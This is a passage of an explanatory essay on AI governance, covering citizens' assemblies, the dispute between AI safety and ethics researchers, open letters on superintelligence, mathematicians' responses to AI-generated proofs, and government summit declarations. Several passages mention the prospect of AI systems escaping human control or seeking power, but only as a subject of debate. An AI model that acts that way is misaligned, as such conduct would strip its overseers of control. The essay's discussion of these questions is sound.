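Taiwan has a clearer example of a law that followed an assembly. In March 2024 its digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers to reflect the population. They met online in small groups to discuss how to deal with false information and fraud, including ads that used AI to fake celebrity endorsements. Participants strongly supported making online platforms verify advertisers. In July 2024 the legislature passed a fraud law that requires this and can make platforms share liability for victims' losses.

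In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Tang, Frazier (2026) points out that polls show only broadly how people might judge different proposals. The Taiwanese participants could compare specific measures and hear objections to them. Still, fraudulent advertisements were already notorious, so the law might have passed anyway. The subject was also relatively easy to agree on, since hardly anyone defends fraud.

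### Evaluations built from people's own reports

An assembly meets for a few days, while people's experience of AI keeps changing. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) proposes building evaluations of AI from public feedback. The proposal rests on two premises: that members of the public have important things to say about their experiences with AI but decision-makers rarely listen, and that evaluations can influence major decisions. The premise about evaluations is plausible in machine learning because researchers already compete on test scores, so a developer who would never read an assembly's report might respond to a bad score.

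Dai's main difficulty is deciding who "the public" is. It could mean users, whose conversations and online posts show how they use AI. Dai has studied posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, but calls the forum's users a very particular choice of public. Records of conversations also don't show why people asked for something or what happened afterwards. An AI system can also affect people who never use it. In the invented health service, doctors would use the diagnostic tool, so a study of its users would miss the patients.

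Researchers can instead recruit people and ask them detailed questions, but then they learn less about how people behave in ordinary life. Dai also notes that academic studies typically offer up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states, and it is hard to know how that affects who takes part. Opinion polls have similar problems with representativeness, and Dai trusts them only for rough judgements of the public mood.

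Another approach is to let anyone report a problem, so that people decide for themselves what is worth reporting. But some people are much more likely to report than others. The diagnostic tool misdiagnoses 72 of 900 city patients and 28 of 100 country patients. If half of the misdiagnosed patients in each place complained, the health service would receive 36 complaints from the city (4% of patients) and 14 from the country (14%), and would notice the problem. If only a tenth of the misdiagnosed country patients complained, it would receive about three complaints from the country (3%), and the tool would seem to work slightly better there. Many patients would also not know that their diagnosis was wrong.

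### What each method costs and changes

| Method | Who takes part | What they may change | Cost | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community research (*Making good*) | 47 people, recruited locally | Nothing directly; researchers publish their views | About six months' work, including six community researchers | Many participants felt better prepared to question decisions about AI |
| Swiss assembly | 40 people, weighted draw from 177 volunteers | They advise politicians and society | 7,000 letters; four days per member | 20 proposals; no known government decision |
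| Snohomish assembly | 29 people, drawn from those who answered 15,000 letters | They advise the county council | About $14,500 in stipends, plus staff, letters and childcare | Some members changed their views; councillors promised to consider the proposals |
| Taiwanese assembly | About 450 people, drawn from those who answered text messages | They advise the ministry | 200,000 text messages and online meetings | A law with similar measures four months later |
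| Public feedback (Dai) | Users, study participants or anyone who reports | Possibly a system's test results | Probably low per report; somebody has to check and analyse them | A proposal, with early studies of users' posts |

None of these groups could make a binding decision. The effects listed in the table are of very different kinds, and only the Taiwanese case includes a change in the law.

### Small numbers, framing and the duty to act

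Critics can fairly ask why 29 people should speak for 870,000. One answer is that an assembly is more like a jury than a poll, because it is meant to find out what ordinary people conclude after studying a question. But the result could depend on who took part, since six of the 29 could block a recommendation under the 80% threshold. The head of Civic Genius told Barrett and Greene that different groups within the assembly had come up with similar ideas, which suggested broad appeal. But the groups had heard the same speakers, which could explain some of the similarity. Two separate assemblies with different speakers would be a better test.

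Organisers also influence the result through the questions they ask. According to KNKX, the subject in Snohomish was how the county should use AI, "or if it should at all". The organisers' announcement, *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* from the National Civic League, described the subject as how the county should use AI to make services "more effective and efficient", which assumes that the county will use it. In one exercise, members acted out a call about a heart attack to an AI phone system that failed to understand it. One member said that nearly everybody hated AI calls by the end of that weekend. They may have hated them already, but a scene in which the system saved the caller could have led to a different discussion.

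Jessica Rhodes, a member who opposed AI, complained that facilitators dismissed concerns about the environment. The facilitators replied that they had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to add them as an appendix.

Letting participants choose the subject reduces this problem, but it can lead to very general statements. The Swiss members chose their own issues, and the British participants began by discussing a good life as a whole. Both groups made some very general statements, such as that AI should serve human beings. Participants in Snohomish had a narrower question and wrote rules that a council could vote on, such as a duty to check by hand any automated result that harms a resident. A community could use both methods, first asking openly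 what matters and then giving a second group a specific decision to examine.

The lack of any duty to act on an assembly's recommendations is harder to fix. The Ada Lovelace Institute has noted doubts about whether governments are able or willing to take the results of public participation seriously. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that an Irish parliamentary committee proposed a citizens' assembly on AI among the 85 recommendations of its first interim report. The committee repeated the proposal in its second, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

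Elected councillors can reasonably reply that voters can remove them but not an assembly. The Everett Herald's editorial *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* supported the Snohomish assembly and treated the county's usual public hearings as a final check on the assembly's proposals. Non-binding advice can also matter. An Irish assembly on abortion had no power to change the constitution, but its recommendations led to a 2018 referendum that changed it. A government could at least promise in advance to answer each recommendation publicly, with reasons.

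Some people want assemblies to have a larger role. The University of Edinburgh's report calls for a permanent UK assembly on AI. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a global assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to help slow the development of dangerously powerful systems. Independence would protect the assembly from the companies' framing, but it would also mean that nobody had to carry out its decisions. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that members can set norms for safety and responsibility but usually lack the knowledge to diagnose a technical failure, and that giving them the necessary details could itself be dangerous.

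## Researchers dispute safety, ethics and progress, from 2023

Two communities of researchers study how AI can cause harm. AI safety researchers focus on accidents and catastrophes, including the possibility that people lose control of very capable systems. AI ethics researchers focus on discrimination, rights and the power of large companies. Each group has accused the other of working on the wrong problem, and since 2023 they have argued about it in newspapers and open letters as well as at conferences.

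### What divides safety from ethics

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) compare the popular picture of safety and ethics researchers as two hostile camps with the views those researchers hold. They think the dispute stems partly from a disagreement about probability. Safety researchers generally expect developers will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future.

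The two groups also tend to have different values. Safety researchers mostly want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already disadvantaged.

Suppose a funder can pay for work that corrects errors in medical AI and saves 1,000 lives, or for work that makes human extinction slightly less likely. With eight billion people alive, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, but lowering it by one in ten million saves 800. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, so two careful funders could choose differently. Counting future generations would favour the work on extinction, while giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour the medical work if poor patients suffer most of the errors.

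Some complaints are more personal. Ethics researchers describe the safety community as wealthy, highly educated and insular, and say its warnings draw money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers reply that their critics often use insults instead of arguments, for example by calling language models "spicy autocorrect". That label seems less apt now that language models solve famous problems in mathematics. But a very capable model can still discriminate, so capability doesn't settle which harms deserve more attention.

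Bristow and colleagues also find that both groups support many of the same regulations and doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously. Many researchers don't fit into either group.

### How the safety community grew

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how people come to share the AI safety community's assumptions. They trace the community partly to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. They studied four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

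In their account, recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other. A student might read about extinction on a forum, take an introductory course, and then get career advice and a grant from people with the same concerns. The student's posts may later persuade someone else. A funder who offers a prize chooses the question and usually the judges, which gives entrants a reason to accept the question's assumptions. Members of the community have since taken jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence what other people think AI safety means.

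This helps explain how an assumption could spread largely unchallenged, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false. Most academic fields recruit students and fund work that their senior members consider important. Some of the best-known people who warn about extinction, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, became worried late in long careers in mainstream machine learning, so the community's courses and grants can't explain their views.

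### A broader definition of safety

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a definition of AI safety that would cover most of both communities' work. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and using AI. By that definition, research on biased hiring software and research on systems that might escape human control are both safety research.

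Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but use a narrower one in practice. As evidence, they quote papers, websites and mission statements that describe the field mainly in terms of future catastrophes. One influential paper, for example, defines safety research as work to make machine learning "more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks are rare, extreme events, so "beneficial" here mostly means avoiding disasters. Other researchers treat safety as a branch of engineering, which leaves out theoretical work on whether AI agents would seek power.

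Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the narrow definition separates problems with the same cause. Language models, for example, can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from. They say the definition also affects whom politicians invite for advice on safety, and lets a company advertise its work on future catastrophes while resisting rules about present harm. They recommend that AI companies stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that the two communities publish in the same places.

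Their quotations show how prominent people describe the field, but not how its funders divide their money. There are also good reasons for a narrower field. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but nobody would be left to learn from one that caused extinction, so researchers would need methods of control before dangerous systems exist. Companies also have some commercial reason to fix faults that customers notice, but less to prepare for a disaster that has never happened.

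Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a broader field could still prioritize work on catastrophes if it did more to reduce harm. But they say that research on existing systems is much easier to assess. Reviewers in a merged field might therefore prefer it even if work on future systems mattered more.

Even the broader definition of AI safety covers only harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude research on helping people flourish and much of the work on whether those who control AI have a legitimate claim to power. Many ethics researchers care most about that question, so a merger on these terms might not satisfy them.

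### Three open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The signatories wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, which puts the burden of proof on developers. They did not specify how to measure the effects, but they said that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions.

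Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other ethics researchers replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds. They wanted governments to address what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. No major laboratory announced a pause.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement was much easier for them to accept than a pause, because it did not require them to change anything. Most AI researchers may not share its priority, since only 3% of those in the 2024 UCL survey named existential risk as their main worry.

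The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

Under the two conditions, scientists would decide whether superintelligence was safe, and the public would decide whether it was wanted. Even a system that would cure most diseases would fail to meet them if the public refused it. But the organisers did not say how many scientists make a consensus, which countries' publics count or how to measure their support.

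The scientific condition has a further problem, because a first test of superintelligence might itself be dangerous. A drug maker can get the safety evidence regulators require by testing a new drug on a few volunteers. For superintelligence, scientists would have to reach agreement from theory and from weaker systems. Supporters of the ban could answer that if this isn't enough to convince scientists, nobody should run the test.

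### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of superintelligence that such letters rely on. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the slower changes in how organisations work. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, which took decades. Hospitals and banks also have good reasons to be careful about adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect society to have time to adapt, and they think AI does good or harm mainly through how people use it.

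This leads them to different policies. A request for a language model to write a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put more effort into defences such as email filters than into making the model refuse. They warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of damage, including discrimination and job losses.

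Their argument is strongest where a change needs a regulator's approval or a new building. It is weaker in fields with few such obstacles, such as mathematics, where a company can publish a proof as soon as its model finds one.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊 reported in *数学在被毁灭？* (2026) that the model took 88 hours.

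Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies were using their subject. One of them, Tao (2026), posted the text on his blog with an introduction, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is "only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal of conceptual understanding". In the past, someone who solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. A solution was therefore a good sign that understanding had grown.

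A company needs only the solution to show what its model can do. The medallists say that companies rush to announce results without isolating the new methods or citing earlier work properly. They fear that producing answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas and stop mathematicians from passing on their knowledge. They also expect other scientific and creative professions to face the same problems later.

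In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) tells a childhood story that supports part of the letter's argument. At about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He wrote down cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), took the differences between neighbours (7, 19, 37, 61), and repeated the process on the results (12, 18, 24, then 6, 6). He found that for nth powers, the repeated differences always reach a constant, n × (n − 1) × … × 1, which for cubes is 6. He didn't prove the theorem, but he later understood such sequences much better than he otherwise would have.

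The story also shows a limit of the medallists' argument, since a solved problem can still teach a beginner. Gowers had started with the case of cubes, which Euler had settled more than 200 years earlier. The loss is more serious for young researchers, who need unsolved problems to build their reputations.

Gowers's main reason for not signing the declaration was that mathematicians want different things. Some solve problems to gain understanding, while others seek understanding to solve problems. He thinks many mathematicians, himself included, could read the declaration as a judgment that their temperament is wrong. He has had early access to OpenAI's models but says the company has never paid him.

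Other critics pointed to mathematicians' own habits. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, notes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, denies that the profession has nurtured its students and ideas with care. Pachter also finds it ironic that the medallists complained of haste in a declaration they had no time to consult on. Tao had called the lack of consultation unfortunate, but more than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September.

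Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind writing for himself, gave the most direct defence of AI proofs. He argued that mathematicians already use theorems they don't fully understand, just as people use satellite navigation without knowing how to find longitude, and he called understanding "in some sense, a luxury". His argument is convincing for a theorem that an engineer needs, but less so for one that people value mainly for the ideas behind it. Stanislav Smirnov, one of the medallists, made a similar distinction to the Chinese magazine. When friends told him that mathematicians were complaining like labourers replaced by an excavator, he answered that an excavator is faster on an archaeological site but may destroy what people came to find.

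Neither side has asked the public, which pays for much of mathematics, how it weighs useful results against human understanding.

Some mathematicians reached a conclusion closer to the safety researchers'. Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician and not the critic of data science cited earlier, announced that 42 mathematicians in the Royal Society had written to its president about existential risk. According to Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, they argued that mathematicians can see for themselves how worrying the speed of AI development is. Their experience is good evidence of that speed, but weaker evidence about whether people will lose control of AI.

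### What OpenAI changed

After the declaration, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Gowers and Hairer, one of the medallists who signed the declaration. Hairer explains in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that members take no payment and have accepted no limits on what they say publicly, apart from confidentiality. The group can advise companies but cannot make decisions for them.

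AGMAI asked mathematicians how companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. Its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), opens with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. On 6 October OpenAI published work on 372 open problems and said it had drawn on the group's advice.

| AGMAI's advice | What OpenAI did |
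|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Continued |
| Release results promptly | Published hundreds of manuscripts |
| Show how the model reached its results | Published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for ten results |
| Have a computer check proofs that no person understands | Supplied complete computer-checked proofs for 42% of the problems |

The comparison draws on *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Leech et al. add that 63% of the problems had full solutions and that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 in all. By 10 October, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

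Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about its method, so nobody could tell whether the model's ability would extend beyond mathematics. The lack of detail also matters for the medallists' argument, because mathematicians who want to learn from a proof would often like to know which approaches failed.

OpenAI went further on 26 October, when it released three more discoveries. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said OpenAI had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. OpenAI thereby accepted the medallists' distinction between a proof and understanding, and left much of the slower work to people outside the company.

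OpenAI disagreed that it should stop. In November it wrote in *Our new blog for science* that speeding up scientific discovery is one of the best ways to pursue its mission of benefiting all of humanity. The declaration and the advice therefore changed how the company released its results, but not its view that faster discovery is a benefit.

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October to discuss changes of their own. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities change what they reward, which was Doğan's main complaint. It also recommends more support for students and large shared libraries of computer-checked proofs.

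### Who gets the credit

Mathematicians had begun to organise before the Navier–Stokes result. The idea for the Leiden Declaration came from a workshop in the Netherlands in September 2025, according to Universiteit Leiden (2026). Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven, told Scientific American that companies often keep important details private. Google DeepMind, for example, took more than a year to publish the methods behind a system that had solved three competition problems. By the time Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* reported on the declaration, more than 2,100 mathematicians had signed it and the International Mathematical Union had endorsed it.

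The declaration reserves credit for people, but companies follow different rules, as Quanta Magazine explains in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. AGMAI describes the traditional standard, which requires authors to understand their argument, check it and take responsibility for it. A company that takes responsibility for a proof none of its staff understands meets only part of that standard.

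Credit also affects who benefits, because mathematicians get jobs and grants for the results they publish. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had published progress on questions related to Navier–Stokes the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster had used an OpenAI coding tool on unpublished drafts and suspected that OpenAI's model had learned from them. OpenAI denied this but said it could not completely rule out that user data in training had indirectly influenced the model. If even the company can't trace such an influence, people applying a rule that gives credit to humans will not always be able to tell which humans deserve it.

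### Whether Anthropic is a safe company

Anthropic had made safety a central aim, but on 18 November 2026, the day before it first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite its decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they presumably disagree about what a safe company would do.

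Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the same organisation's extinction statement in 2023, and the company doesn't deny the danger. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that researchers need access to the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe. When the company dropped the commitments, it said that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Amodei has also asked the US government for a limited exemption from competition law so that companies can discuss safety, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

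Anthropic compares its work with a race led by less careful companies, while its critics compare it with a world in which the leading companies stop. Anthropic's comparison is the right one if its rivals would go ahead whatever it did. But each rival can say the same about Anthropic, and every new model Anthropic releases gives them another reason to hurry.

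## Governments change what they ask of AI, from 2023

A company that slows down alone may only fall behind a rival, but governments can set rules for every company in their territory and try to agree on common rules with other governments. Since November 2023 they have met at four AI summits. Each ended with a declaration about what AI should achieve, and the wording shows how official ideas of good AI have changed.

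### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They affirmed that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible "for the good of all". They mentioned bias and privacy, but their agenda for further work covered the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They thought these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

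In Seoul six months later, ten countries and the EU, without China, agreed on the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They set innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. They also wanted to use AI to protect democratic values and the rule of law, which the Bletchley text doesn't mention and which China would presumably have resisted.

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The statement's priorities included wider access to AI and environmental sustainability. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), participants wrote that AI's promise is best realised "only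 when its benefits are shared by humanity". Most of their proposals concern training, cheaper access to AI, and ways to copy successful uses from one country to another.

| Summit | Who is to benefit | By what measure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Everyone | Progress on the UN goals; safety tests of frontier models | Each government, with a strong responsibility on developers |
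| Seoul, 2024 | Everyone, with smaller gaps between and within countries | The UN goals; protection of rights and democratic values | Governments, working with companies, academics and civil society |
| Paris, 2025 | People and the planet | Wider access; sustainability | Each country, which owns its "transition" strategy |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Humanity, partly through each country's own citizens | How widely people use AI and can afford it; skills | Each country, through voluntary measures |

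None of the four groups set a target that a government could fail to meet. The later texts also put less emphasis on danger. "Risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley text, counting variants, four times in the shorter Seoul text and never in the New Delhi text. The New Delhi text also omits "safety" and "human rights" but uses "voluntary" ten times. Word counts are a crude guide, because governments and companies dealt with safety in separate documents at Seoul, and the New Delhi text has a passage on security. Still, the New Delhi text gives little indication that anyone had feared a catastrophe.

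The New Delhi participants also came close to treating adoption as a benefit in itself when they called for "wide-scale diffusion" of AI uses. A health ministry could follow that advice by installing the diagnostic tool from the first section in every clinic, including the rural ones where it makes care worse. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), companies at the summit separately committed to gathering evidence on jobs, skills and productivity. That evidence could help show whether adoption does any good.

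### Two refusals in Paris

About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, but Britain and the United States did not. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a British spokesperson who said the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and was too weak on national security. A minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), gave nearly the same explanation in a letter that July. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was hard to identify anything in the statement that the government disagreed with.

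A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi text, which is no clearer about global governance and doesn't mention national security, so the official explanation is hard to accept in full. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington, and the evidence doesn't show whether it had.

The United States gave no reasons, and the Law Gazette wrote that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". Vice President JD Vance had told the summit he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reports that he warned too much regulation could prevent a new industrial revolution. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* quotes him describing the benefit of AI as making "us" more productive,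 more prosperous and more free.

The United States signed in New Delhi too. The voluntary measures and the promise to respect national sovereignty probably made that easier.

People who otherwise disagreed about how to govern AI welcomed the move away from safety. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for defending "permissionless innovation", in which people can try a new technology without first asking a regulator. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called his speech "a much-needed paradigm shift". In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also welcomed the Paris statement's new emphasis, but they wanted more international governance. Only safety campaigners regretted the change itself. In Transformer's *Leaked* (2025), the campaigner Andrea Miotti complained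 that the draft omitted the security risks of superintelligent AI.

### What changed at the safety institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Birtwistle among the critics. It also reported that when Rishi Sunak founded the institute in 2023, he wanted it to explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme.

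Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", which was partly true. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of his department dealt with bias, and that the country could not ignore risks from criminals or from "the models themselves". In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

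Researchers who worry about losing control of AI therefore kept their place in the institute, while those who worry about discrimination had to look elsewhere in government. Harding and Kirk-Giannini advise AI companies against this kind of separation. The separation matters less if the other offices have comparable money and access to unreleased models, but Kyle mentions neither in his letter.

The United States went further. The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops methods of measurement. In 2023 a NIST official hoped its research would let AI "benefit all people in a safe and equitable way". In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and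 to resist foreign regulation of American technology.

That autumn the centre tested the skill and security of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also reported that they repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The centre was still judging the values in a model's answers, but it was now looking for different ones.

### The American definition of a good model

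In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that described a race for "global dominance". The plan promised gains for American workers, but its main measure of success was national leadership, the goal most earlier national strategies had named. It also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its guidance on AI risk. It still supported research on how models work and how to control them, so some safety research continued under other names.

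On the same day President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy:

- **Truth-seeking:** a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

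This is one of the most explicit official accounts of what makes a model good. In this account, a good model benefits users who want accurate answers, and the buyer decides whether a model provides them.

Defenders of neutrality have a good example in Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced pictures of America's founders as people of other races. In Paris, Vance cited its picture of a Black George Washington, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Says AI Will Never Replace Humans*. Hardly anyone thinks a request for a historical portrait should produce that. Neutrality is also popular. The Americans who helped write Anthropic's public constitution put more weight on objectivity and impartiality than the company had.

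Critics object that a government can't make models neutral by naming one ideology it dislikes. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, urged AI companies to resist what he saw as the government using its power to push them towards the administration's politics. The order's two conditions can also conflict. The order counts "unconscious bias" among the ideas that DEI brings into models, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites several studies in which language models trained to avoid openly prejudiced statements still associated different groups of people with different qualities. If a federal official asked a model whether it might treat two job applicants differently because of their names, a truthful answer would mention this research, and a strict reader of the order could call that answer ideological.

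The order is milder than its title suggests. It covers only federal purchases, allows for technical limits and lets companies comply by disclosing documents such as the instructions they give a model. It could still affect other users, because a company may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to keep a separate version for the government.

The administration later paid more attention to AI's dangers. Riso (2026) reports in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* that in June 2026 it issued an order on government assessment of advanced models, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Another order led to restrictions on access to some of Anthropic's models over alleged security concerns. Riso, who works for an EU research agency, concludes that Europeans could lose access to advanced AI through a decision they had no part in. The promise made in New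 Delhi to share AI's benefits with humanity would not protect them from this.

### China and the United Nations

Chinese officials have talked about benefit more consistently. In October 2023 the government used its Global AI Governance Initiative to call for "people-centred" AI that serves human well-being, respects national sovereignty and does not divide countries into exclusive groups. In July 2025, three days after the American plan, China published its own action plan for global cooperation and proposed a new international AI organisation.

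At home, China's government has been more specific. Its 2023 rules require chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Like the American order, the rules define a good model partly by its politics, but they demand loyalty to stated values rather than neutrality, and they cover services offered to the public, not only government purchases. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the government aimed for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Unlike the summit texts, this policy sets concrete targets, but they measure adoption, so China could meet them without anyone checking whether patients or pupils were better off.

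Chinese officials have also acknowledged AI's dangers. The 2023 initiative called for AI to remain under human control, and the following month China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm.

The United Nations has tried to separate the facts about AI from policy decisions. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any one country or institution, to summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Assembly also set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military AI.

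Under this arrangement, the panel could report how many jobs AI has displaced, but governments would have to judge whether cheaper services make up for the loss. The United States opposed even this limited role, and it and Paraguay cast the only votes against the panel's members when the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026. The limit on how many experts can come from one country should give the panel a wider range of researchers than most AI conferences have, but the panel can't fill gaps in the research it summarises because it doesn't run its own studies.

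### How researchers reach policymakers

Governments need researchers to tell them what AI can do, and researchers bring assumptions about which effects matter. *The Stories We Govern By* compares one text from each of three groups: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which wants technology to serve marginalised communities and defends the right to refuse harmful systems. Andreessen's belief that "everything good is downstream of growth" resembles Vance's speech, while the Bletchley passage on catastrophe is closer to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's concerns. These similarities don't prove influence, and one text can't represent a whole group.

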